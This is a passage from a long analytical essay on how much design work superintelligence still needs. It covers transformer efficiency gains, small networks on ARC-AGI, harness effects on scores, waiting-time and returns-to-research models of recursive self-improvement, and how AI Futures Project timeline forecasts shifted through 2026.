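The team then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If the gap keeps widening at the same rate, switching to the transformer had cut the computation needed by a factor of 352 by the time models reached their 2023 size. Chinchilla scaling, a better way of dividing computation between model size and data, cut it by another factor of 3.7. Everything else the team counted cut it by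 a factor of about 2.6.

These factors multiply to roughly the 3,360-fold total that Gundlach and colleagues report. Because the gains multiply, they compare the logarithms of the gains. On that scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total, and the two large changes together account for 88%. A factor of 6.5 is still needed to reach the 22,000-fold gain. Even if hundreds of small ideas supplied all of it, the two large changes would still account for about 70% of the 22,000-fold gain on the logarithmic scale.

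That would be good evidence for large insights if the extrapolation were reliable. Epoch AI objects that the LSTM experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude short of the scale in question. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that LSTMs might scale better if somebody searched thoroughly for the best settings, as researchers spent years doing for transformers.

Tomasik writes that no single AI advance has been an astronomical improvement, and suggests that the most groundbreaking ones might cut error rates in half. An improvement of that size can be very large when measured in computation. On the curve that Gundlach and colleagues measured for transformers, halving the avoidable part of the loss without a new idea takes about 1,700 times more computation.

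Much of the transformer's benefit arrived long after its invention in 2017, as companies paid for larger training runs. At the smallest scales, Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain from all sources at under 100-fold. Measured algorithmic progress can therefore continue even when nobody is having new ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only to the extent that there is enough training computation to exploit them. In that case, researchers who found much better algorithms overnight would still have to wait for more chips to benefit from them.

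Better data may have mattered more than better algorithms. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026, reports results from small models trained on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, with one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data alone reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and newer recipes alone reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, well short of the 44-fold that multiplying the two figures would give.

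The largest of these runs was tiny by industry standards. Small models can't learn as much, so they benefit unusually strongly from carefully chosen text. The experiment also doesn't test much of what newer recipes are designed to do, such as keeping a training run stable on a huge number of chips.

It is hard to say whether the gains from data came from few ideas or many. Some came from one general technique, in which a program learns to predict which texts will improve a model and discards the rest. But Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. This is closer to Hanson's picture of many separate details.

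Both studies also leave out reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this one change was worth as much as ten times more pre-training computation.

### Very small networks on ARC-AGI

An ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Since every puzzle has a different rule, general knowledge is of limited use. In 2025 some very small networks did surprisingly well on these puzzles.

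The first was the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters. Its creators reported a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1 after training on only 1,000 tasks, and credited its brain-inspired architecture. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, checked the claim in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on those from the harder ARC-AGI-2, according to the summary *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*.

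In ARC Prize's ablations, an ordinary transformer of similar size did almost as well as the brain-inspired architecture. Most of the benefit came from an outer loop, which feeds the network's draft answer back to it for repeated improvement. Training on altered copies of each puzzle was also critical. Most of the network's score came from memorising solutions to the particular tasks in the test, with little carried over from other puzzles.

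The Tiny Recursive Model kept the loop and dropped the hierarchy. It used a single network of about 7 million parameters, while Kimi K3 has 400,000 times as many. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and its paper won first prize from ARC Prize. Another winning entry, CompressARC, had no earlier training and learned from each puzzle separately. It scored between 20% and 34% on ARC-AGI-1.

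This seems to support a compact core, since removing a complicated part did no harm and one simple idea accounted for most of the performance. But the Tiny Recursive Model also depends on a lot of help. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that 10.75 percentage points of its score came from running it on 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle and taking a vote. The network also receives a label that identifies each puzzle, and it solved none when the label was blank or random. It had learned those puzzles during training, which took more than 48 hours on four high-end chips, according to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025).

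A program that can only solve puzzles, and needs new training for new ones, is weak evidence about superintelligence. The ablations are better evidence about how people credit ideas for a system's success. HRM's creators published an explanation of why it worked, and a few experiments showed that the explanation was mostly wrong, but most AI systems don't get such a check.

### One model in two harnesses

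ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on it in two harnesses on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other.

The harnesses differ mainly in memory. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests, and compresses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work.

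The better result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. With reasoning off, Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. This was 34 points higher than its score in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning.

Part of a system's ability therefore depends on design outside the trained model, and a forecaster who looks only at the model can miss it. In this case, though, the model mattered more. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8% in the Standard harness. Changing only the model added 55 points, compared with 37 for changing only the harness.

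Those 37 points didn't require much design either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar change for GPT-5.6 Sol as switching on retained reasoning and compression. Nobody had to write a module for each game. The settings may depend on more design than this suggests if OpenAI had to train its models to use them well.

Strands Agents, a company that makes harnesses, claims an even larger effect. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* says that Claude Opus 5 reached that score with the company's software, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. Nobody has independently verified this. However, ARC Prize reports that one prize-winning entry in the ARC-AGI-3 competition got its best score with all its extra machinery turned off. Good memory evidently helps a great deal, but a more elaborate harness isn't always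 better.

Astra's play also bears on the old argument about explicit rules. It wrote down each game's workings as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of them. Marcus and Russell expected that engineers would have to add something like this to neural networks, but here a trained model produced it, at least in small games.

### Counting ideas afterwards

Counting insights in hindsight leaves out the proposals that failed. If one proposal in 500 succeeds, a system with four great ideas took about 2,000 attempts, but the finished program contains only the four. The history of the transformer can therefore look like a single leap even if finding the next design of that kind would take thousands of failed attempts.

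The count also depends on how people group ideas. Some people count the transformer as one idea, but it combines attention, shortcuts between layers and a way of keeping signals in a stable range, all of which other researchers had already published. Historians who agree on these facts could still count one idea, or four if they include each component as well as the combination.

Even the measured rate of progress depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same efficient system of specialised subnetworks. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs improves by about 63% a year. But they are twice as efficient as ordinary transformers in every year, so the rate of progress against that baseline is zero.

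Ablations can make small but indispensable ideas look unimportant. Suppose a very large training run needs ten tricks to keep it from breaking down. An experimenter who removed them one at a time from a small run that is stable without them would see almost no change and conclude that none of them mattered. Some of the changes Gundlach and colleagues tested are of this kind, with little effect on efficiency but a real effect on stability.

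Scale also makes good ideas harder to recognise. An idea that helps only in large models can look modest, or even harmful, in a small experiment. Epoch AI also cites Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Progress might be slow even if it needs only a few more ideas, because it takes an expensive training run to tell which ones they are.

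The choice of fields also biases the count. Katja Grace, who studied decades of progress in chess, Go and several kinds of mathematical software, found mostly small improvements that formed fairly smooth curves. She warned that her estimates were probably optimistic, partly because progress is likely to be faster on problems with good measures of success. Go, text prediction and ARC-AGI all have such measures, and a few ideas were enough for a great deal of progress on them. Fields without such measures may need more ideas.

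## How the amount of missing design turns into a date

Estimating a date requires knowing both how many ideas are missing and how fast researchers find them. A simple waiting-time model shows how the two combine, but it is only an illustration because nobody knows the real numbers.

### A steady rate of discovery

Suppose full superintelligence needs k more insights, and researchers find them one after another at random times, averaging v a year. The mean wait for all k is k/v years. The standard deviation, which measures how far the actual wait tends to fall from the mean, is √k/v years.

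At one insight every two years (v = 0.5), the mean wait is 4 years for 2 insights, 24 years for 12 and 240 years for 120, with standard deviations of about 3, 7 and 22 years. As with Hanson's many parts, the standard deviation shrinks as a share of the wait, from 71% with 2 insights to 9% with 120. A more complex design would therefore mean a later but proportionally more predictable date, provided the forecaster knew the number of insights needed (k) and the rate at which they arrive (v).

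A large k doesn't have to mean a long wait, because insights differ in size. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a project to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Contributors made 82 successive improvements, which made training 33 times faster, or about 4.4% faster per improvement. METR estimates that each 1% gain took roughly 16 hours of work, so the whole series would have taken a little under three person-years. METR calls the estimate very uncertain, and most of the time went into ideas that failed. Engineers might also build Hanson's thousands of modules quickly. If superintelligence needed 10,000 modules and engineers finished 1,000 a year, the work would take ten years, less than half the 24 years needed for 12 insights at one every two years.

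### A growing rate of discovery

AI research has attracted far more people and money in recent years, so the rate of discovery may be rising too. If it starts at v and grows continuously at a rate g, the expected number of insights reaches k after:

T = ln(1 + gk/v) / g

With v again starting at 0.5, this gives:

| Missing insights | Steady rate | Rate grows 10% a year | Rate grows 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
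| 2 | 4 years | 3.4 years | 2.6 years |
| 12 | 24 years | 12.2 years | 7.0 years |
| 120 | 240 years | 32.2 years | 14.3 years |

If insights arrive at a steady rate, ten times as much missing design takes ten times as long. With 30% growth, it takes only about twice as long, because the rate doubles every 2.3 years and about half of the 120 insights arrive in the last 2.3 years. So someone who thinks 120 insights are missing but expects this growth should expect superintelligence sooner than someone who thinks 12 are missing and expects no growth.

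This greatly weakens Tomasik's argument from complexity, but only if the growth lasts. If the rate grew by 30% a year for seven years and then levelled off, 120 insights would take more than 33 years instead of 14. Growth could level off if companies ran short of money, chips or electricity, or if they faced political opposition. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

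### When the number of insights is unknown

Not knowing k removes most of the predictability that many steps would bring. If 2, 12 and 120 missing insights are equally likely, the average wait at a steady rate is 89 years. Two of the three possibilities give 24 years or less, but the long wait for 120 insights pulls the average up. If the rate grows 30% a year, the average falls to 8 years and disagreement about k matters much less.

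Time spent waiting is also some evidence about k. If two insights were enough, the chance of still waiting after ten years at the steady rate would be only 4%. So a forecaster who initially thought 2, 12 and 120 equally likely, and then saw ten years pass without superintelligence, should lower the probability that two are enough from a third to about 2%. The same ten years would barely help to decide between 12 and 120.

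Transformative AI may need only some of the insights that superintelligence needs. If it needs 12 of the 120 and researchers find those first, then with 30% growth transformative AI arrives after 7 years and superintelligence after 14. But if the insights come in random order, the last of the 12 will on average be about the 112th discovery, so transformative AI will arrive only about three months before superintelligence. Companies have good reason to look for the most profitable ideas first, though they can't always choose which ones they find.

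### Parallel work and slow experiments

The model assumes that researchers find the insights one after another. If a separate team looks for each insight at the same time, and each team takes two years on average, the wait ends when the slowest team finishes:

mean wait = 2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/k) years

That comes to 3 years for 2 insights, 6.2 for 12 and 10.7 for 120. But the last case requires 120 teams, each as productive as the entire field was in the original model. It also requires that no insight depend on another, because a team can't start on an insight that builds on one nobody has found yet.

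More researchers also help only if they do different work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that a second factory can double output, while a second team that writes the same paper adds almost nothing. Today's engineers could not double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many of them there were, because they would need several rounds of finding, making and testing changes.

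Trammell therefore thinks progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the technology for dividing research up and combining the results, such as software that coordinates a team of AI agents. If this technology improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, it causes no extra delay. If it improves more slowly, an intelligence explosion takes longer. If it improves too slowly, automation raises the growth rate but doesn't keep it rising indefinitely.

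AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than human ones, since copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs. But they tend to share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He proposes measuring this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT, and seeing when the extra agents mostly duplicate work.

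Slow experiments set a minimum wait. If researchers must confirm each of 120 insights in a three-month training run before looking for the next, the runs alone take 30 years, twice as long as the whole search took with 30% growth. Researchers could avoid much of this delay by testing several ideas in one run or using small models, although the benefits of some ideas appear only at full scale. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers both long training runs and expensive experiments, and argues that possible workarounds could still allow extremely fast progress.

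### Ideas that get harder to find

The calculations so far assume that every insight is equally hard to find. If each one instead takes 10% more work than the one before, 12 insights take 43 years at a steady level of research effort, and 120 take nearly two million years. If effort grows by 30% a year, they take 8.8 and 44 years. Ten times as much missing design then takes five times as long, compared with twice as long when insights are equally hard. How much growing effort limits the delay from extra missing design therefore depends on how quickly insights get harder to find.

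*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) provides the best-known evidence. It measures research effort by dividing research spending by the wages of college graduates, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire. Between 1971 and 2014, the effort devoted to computer chips rose 18-fold, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing by about 35% a year. Each researcher therefore contributed about one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate. Under the paper's most cautious count of the relevant spending, effort still rose eightfold.

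"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports similar declines in farming, medicine and most of the companies it covers. In the American economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort that often to keep growth steady.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". Chips became more than 30 million times as dense over about 25 doublings, and the latest doubling added as much density as all the earlier ones together, so it is unsurprising that it took more researchers than the first. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their paper. The growth rate is still a useful measure for AI timelines because AI systems seem to need repeated doublings of efficiency or computing power to keep improving at a steady pace.

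Bloom and colleagues describe the decline with this equation:

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S

A is the level of technology, S is research effort and α is a constant. The exponent β sets how quickly research gets harder as technology improves. They estimate β at 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the whole economy. Each doubling of chip density therefore makes research about 13% less productive, whereas doubling the productivity of the whole economy makes research less than a tenth as productive. The productivity of chip research fell steeply mainly because chip density doubled so many times.

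Research sometimes gets easier before it gets harder. By two measures, the productivity of cancer research rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell. If Byrnes is right that AI needs a new learning method, improving that method might also get easier at first.

### Tomasik's equations and the returns parameter

AI systems that do research could offset the growing difficulty by adding to research effort. In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik summarises the usual argument for an intelligence explosion with two equations for I, the intelligence of AI systems. While people design them, progress depends on human ability, which he treats as constant:

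dI/dt = c, so I = I₀ + ct

Once AI systems design themselves, progress is proportional to their own intelligence:

dI/dt = aI, so I = I₀ × e^(at)

The left side of each equation is the speed at which intelligence increases, and I₀ is its starting level. The first equation gives a straight line and the second an exponential curve.

Tomasik doubts that this makes an explosion likely, partly because the result depends on the constants. If two systems start at 100, and people add 10 points a year to one while the other improves itself by 2% a year, the second won't catch up for about 133 years. He also sees no reason for progress to stay proportional to intelligence, since the problems could get much harder. He quotes Hanson's comparison with schooling, in which students get better at learning but the value of further lessons eventually falls, because teachers cover the most valuable ideas first.

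Economists can put both possibilities into one equation by adding an exponent λ to research effort in the equation from Bloom and colleagues:

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S^λ

Here A is the efficiency of AI algorithms. If λ is below 1, doubling research effort less than doubles progress, for instance because researchers duplicate one another's work. The returns parameter is r = λ/β. If research effort keeps doubling at a steady pace, A doubles r times for each doubling of effort.

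Once AI does all the research, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. S then grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is greater than 1. Tomasik's exponential curve is the borderline case, where r is exactly 1, and progress slows down if r is less than 1.

With λ equal to 1, the estimates by Bloom and colleagues imply an r of 5 for chips and about 0.3 for the whole economy. Chip progress didn't explode despite the high r, because denser chips don't do chip research by themselves. The condition applies only if the technology can replace the researchers.

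Crossing the threshold also makes less difference at first than it does later. If λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, ten doublings take 25 years with an r of 0.8, ten years with an r of 1 and 6.3 years with an r of 1.2. The next ten doublings take two more years with an r of 1.2 and about 139 more with an r of 0.8.

An acceleration would have to stop when algorithms approached their physical limits, so its size depends on how far away those limits are. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden used a simulation that draws uncertain quantities at random from a range of values. For the distance to the limits, they asked people to guess how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain, and had others review the results. In a later discussion, one of the authors accepted that the range should be much wider,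 which would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. The paper's results therefore depend heavily on guesses about systems nobody has built.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists, applies this kind of model to current AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether better AI speeds up research enough for progress to accelerate without any growth in human staff or computing power. Their condition is:

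r × (research gain per unit of ability) × (gain in ability from better algorithms) > 1

They set r to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the process to keep going, each 4.5-point gain must roughly double research productivity, an increase of about 15% per point.

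The available evidence suggests a gain smaller than 15% per point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported working about four times as fast with Claude's help. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the gain is about 9% per point, compounded. A gain of 15% per point would have made the engineers more than nine times as fast.

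Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point. Faster engineers also don't speed up research by the same factor, because labour is only one of its inputs.

The conclusion is sensitive to r, though. Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency now improves tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still triples each year, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7% per point, so a gain of 9% would exceed it. But research effort has probably grown faster recently, which would bring r back down. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI rose 100-fold in six months. Without better data from the companies, we can't tell which side of the threshold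 they are on.

Feedback can bring dates forward substantially without reaching the threshold. With a gain of 9% per point and r equal to 1, the left side of the condition is about 0.56. If it stayed at that value while people, chips and other inputs kept growing, algorithms would eventually improve about 2.3 times as fast as without the feedback, since 1/(1 − 0.56) is about 2.3. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so an average over the past two years may understate the current gain.

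But a strong feedback loop could still run out of easy improvements, and progress might then come in a spurt and stop. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, to make sense of reports that agents find only the low-hanging fruit. Progress might also come in a spurt and stop if AI could improve only some of the steps in training.

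Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to accelerate first in tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. The acceleration could eventually spread, for instance if AI discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples. Otherwise, full superintelligence would still have to wait for the insights AI couldn't help find. If AI quickly found 100 of 120 missing insights, the remaining 20 would still take 40 years at one every two years.

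## What published forecasts assume about complexity

Anyone who forecasts a date for advanced AI has to assume how much design work remains and how quickly people or machines will do it, though few forecasters state this as a number. In some older forecasts, the wait grows in proportion to the remaining work. In the most detailed current forecast, from the AI Futures Project, additional work delays the date much less because the forecasters expect AI to speed up its own development.

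### Tomasik's 300 years

Tomasik gives a roughly 75% chance of human-level AI within about 300 years, assuming no major disaster such as a nuclear war. This is a personal judgement that isn't based on a model. Complexity is one of his reasons for expecting slow progress. Another is computing power, and in his Center on Long-Term Risk essay he recalls a friend pointing out in early 2014 how severely it limits human-level minds.

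He doesn't say how many of the 300 years he attributes to complexity, but a simple calculation shows roughly how much it could matter. If the chance of success is the same every year, a 75% chance within 300 years means a 50% chance within 150. If the design needs twice as much work and this halves the yearly chance, the chance within 300 years falls to 50%, and it takes 600 years to reach 75%. The calculation assumes a constant pace of research, which is hard to defend because the field has grown so much since 2014.

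### Extrapolating from past insights

The Median Group built an interactive model that forecasts general AI from the accumulation of insights. A forum post, *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model*, quotes the model's central assumption that progress depends on fundamental advances in understanding that let machines do more without using more resources. The model tries to separate these advances from growth in computing power, which is expensive and finite. The post agrees that general AI will need new theoretical breakthroughs.

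The date in a forecast of this kind depends on what share of the necessary insights researchers already have. Suppose they have found insights at a steady rate for the 70 years since AI became a field in 1956. If they have 90% of what they need, the rest will take about eight years. If they have half, the rest will take another 70 years, and if they have a tenth, it will take 630 years.

The forecast date depends more on the share of necessary insights already found than on the total number. Someone who counts the transformer as four insights instead of one will presumably also divide future discoveries more finely, so the date need not change much. But nobody can reliably estimate the share, because it depends on ideas that nobody has had yet.

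### The milestones in the AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project is the research group behind *AI 2027*. It published its current model in December 2025 and has revised its forecasts several times since. The main milestones are:

- Automated coder: an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- Superhuman AI researcher: roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
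- Top-expert-dominating AI: an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- Superintelligence: an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The last of these is what earlier sections called full superintelligence. Top-expert-dominating AI is a more demanding milestone than human-level AI. None of the milestones depends on what happens to the economy, so the model doesn't directly estimate when transformative AI will arrive.

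The model measures progress in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. A tenfold gain in either has the same effect. In the model, an automated coder arrives when effective compute reaches a certain level, and a more complex design would raise that level.

This assumption is nearly the opposite of the Median Group's, because it lets computing power substitute for insight. If coding without human help required an idea that computation couldn't replace, no finite level of computing power would be enough. The group raises a similar doubt about METR's time horizons. It isn't clear how long a task an automated coder would have to manage, or whether any finite length would be enough.

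### Dating the automated coder

Because of such doubts, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to date the automated coder. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In its simplest version, the part of the uplift above 1 grows exponentially, which gives:

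T = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and the uplift an automated coder would provide at 20. He also estimated that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. On those estimates, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and the automated coder arrives in the spring of 2028.

Each doubling of the required uplift adds only five months to the wait, so if an automated coder required an uplift of 200 instead of 20, the wait would be 38 months instead of 21. Someone who accepts the formula can therefore believe the remaining job is far bigger than Kokotajlo thinks and still expect an automated coder before 2030.

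The estimate of today's uplift makes more difference. Employees in an Anthropic survey in April reported an average uplift of about 4, while Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as something like a lower bound. With his other numbers unchanged, the wait is 13 months at an uplift of 4 and 44 months at an uplift of 1.04.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project post asks how a speed-up of any size could show that a company no longer needs programmers. Suppose AI does 95% of the coding instantly and people do the other 5% as slowly as before. Coding is then 20 times as fast (an uplift of 20), but the company still needs its engineers for the remaining 5%. On Hanson's view of intelligence, that 5% could contain hundreds of awkward special cases.

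The full model allows for a long tail of difficult coding tasks but assumes that AI will eventually do all of them, since the forecasters find it unrealistic that people would stay better at some important tasks forever. This seems reasonable, but AI could take much longer to master those tasks than the main trend implies.

The revenue method's forecast depends about as little on how much work remains. The forecasters assume that the leading company's revenue is growing five- to sevenfold a year. At that rate, requiring ten times as much revenue for the automated coder would delay its forecast arrival by 14 to 17 months.

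All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo takes as some reason for confidence. But the same people chose the inputs for every method, and they acknowledge that they may have leaned toward their existing views without noticing.

Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead both adjusted the results for things the model leaves out. The model implicitly assumes that data improve in proportion to algorithms, and Lifland guesses that modelling data separately would lengthen timelines a bit. It might lengthen them a lot if many abilities each need their own practice environments. The model gives a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for unknown problems.

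### Research taste

An automated coder could still be poor at deciding what to investigate. The AI Futures Project calls this skill research taste, and it has a large effect on how soon later milestones follow. One setting in the model controls how fast AI's taste improves, which Kokotajlo puts at 3, Halstead at 2.69 and Lifland at 2.3. Another is the ratio of a top researcher's taste to a median researcher's, which all three put at 4 or slightly above.

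Someone who thinks good research judgement consists of many separate skills should choose a lower value for the rate of improvement. Lifland instead raised his from 2.1 in August, because of an evaluation by P-Zero Research. According to Halstead, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in the preliminary results, but only on tasks with verifiable answers. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, agents using an earlier Claude model had failed to make progress on open-ended questions. Improvement on verifiable tasks may therefore overstate how fast AI is improving at open-ended research.

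The August version of the model also simulates training runs, since a company benefits from many new algorithms only after it has trained a model with them. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

### Why the dates moved

The AI Futures Project's dates have changed a great deal in a year. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the forecasters now expected less help from AI before that point. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave a superhuman AI researcher, a later milestone, only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

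METR's report on Anthropic then brought the dates forward again. In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027; Lifland's median had previously been about 2030. They also gave a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028.

The forecasters had learned that AI might already be speeding up research much more than they had thought, but they had learned little about how complex the design is. METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

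The group estimated the new date for the superhuman researcher in several ways. Simple extrapolations of research taste, of the speed-up that staff report, and of the share of Anthropic's research that AI can do gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The group also took the simulations from its full model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, and their median date was February 2027.

The February date depends on inferring AI's research taste from the speed-up. In the median simulation that matched the speed-up, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. But faster engineering alone could also produce a speed-up of that size, in which case AI might still be unable to do the hardest part of the superhuman researcher's job. The method also relies on simulations that were very unlikely under the model, and the group was still trying to work out where the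 model had gone wrong.

The speed-up is uncertain too. METR would not be surprised if progress at Anthropic were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. At the low end, if AI caused 80% of the increase, AI would have multiplied the rate of progress by only about 1.24. METR says much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the published report had several plausible interpretations.

Reports from Anthropic's staff show how hard it is to forecast a date from a speed-up. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that employees with the best internal model felt about 12 times as productive as without AI. If their coding uplift were also 12, Kokotajlo's August formula would put the automated coder four months away. Yet people still controlled the research, and progress was less than twice as fast as before. Either the employees overestimated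 the benefit, or a company can get a very large uplift and still depend on people for essential work.

The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also expects faster progress but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody tried to slow AI down. He thinks some people are treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only possible.

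Naam is more sceptical. He says the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's models can reliably complete grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implies. His data count most directly against forecasts based on time horizons. They could also help explain how AI can speed up researchers without replacing them, since people can divide a messy project into short tasks to give to AI.

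The AI Futures forecasts also assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible. Amodei has called for a voluntary slowdown, with support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, although Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. If the companies did slow down and superintelligence arrived later than forecast, the delay would not show that its design was more complex than the forecasters had assumed.

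### The interval between milestones

Forecasters disagree as much about the time between milestones as about the dates themselves:

| Forecast | Earlier milestone | Later milestone | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomasik | AI transforms the world later this century | Human-level AI, 75% likely within about 300 years | Possibly more than a century |
| Byrnes | A new learning method does something impressive that language models can't | Full superintelligence, probably 5 to 25 years from 2025 | Two years at most |
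| *AI 2027* | Full coding automation early in 2027 | Full superintelligence by the end of 2027 | Under a year |
| *AI 2027* at 65% of its pace | Full coding automation in late 2027 | Full superintelligence by mid-2029 | About a year and a half |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, likely in 2027 | Top-expert-dominating AI, 35–65% likely before 2028 | Possibly under a year |

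Of these forecasts, only Tomasik's gives a date for something like transformative AI. He expects it to come from many systems in which AI is one component, as it was in the smartphones and social networks of 2000 to 2014. He also expects years or decades to pass between human-level AI and a system much smarter than all of humanity, and that time would be added to the interval in the table.

The slower version of *AI 2027* comes from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, in which Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Before counting any extra help from AI, they expected the real interval to be even longer if growth in computing power and research staff slowed. By August their estimate of the pace had risen to between 70% and 90%.

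Halstead allows for a wide range of intervals between the automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI. In a quarter of his simulations, he sets a minimum of six months to cover delays the model might have missed. Because AI might speed up chip design and production, he also randomly assigns each simulation a maximum of two, five or ten years, or no maximum. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* expected a longer interval than Lifland did, with the automated coder arriving earlier and top-expert-dominating AI later.

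In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats two questions separately: when AI will fully automate its own research, and whether progress will then accelerate to superintelligence. He thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that automation will come sooner, but only moderate evidence for the acceleration. He divides the feedback loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, the labour increases total research effort, and the effort produces better AI.

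Davidson now thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed. The last step also looks somewhat stronger, because part of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning making improvements easier to find. He changed his mind least about the middle step. Research at Anthropic has become about twice as fast without a shortage of computing power for experiments, which rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks. But a shortage could still appear later, and some improvements may work only in larger models. In a revised version of the post, published six days later, he adds that the speed-up might come from better coding, better research or something else.

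If the acceleration happens, superintelligence could arrive before AI has transformed the economy. A superhuman AI researcher might design its successors within months, while companies would need years to build factories and power stations. Thezvi therefore distinguishes the time until an AI system exists from the time until it has some effect on the physical world.

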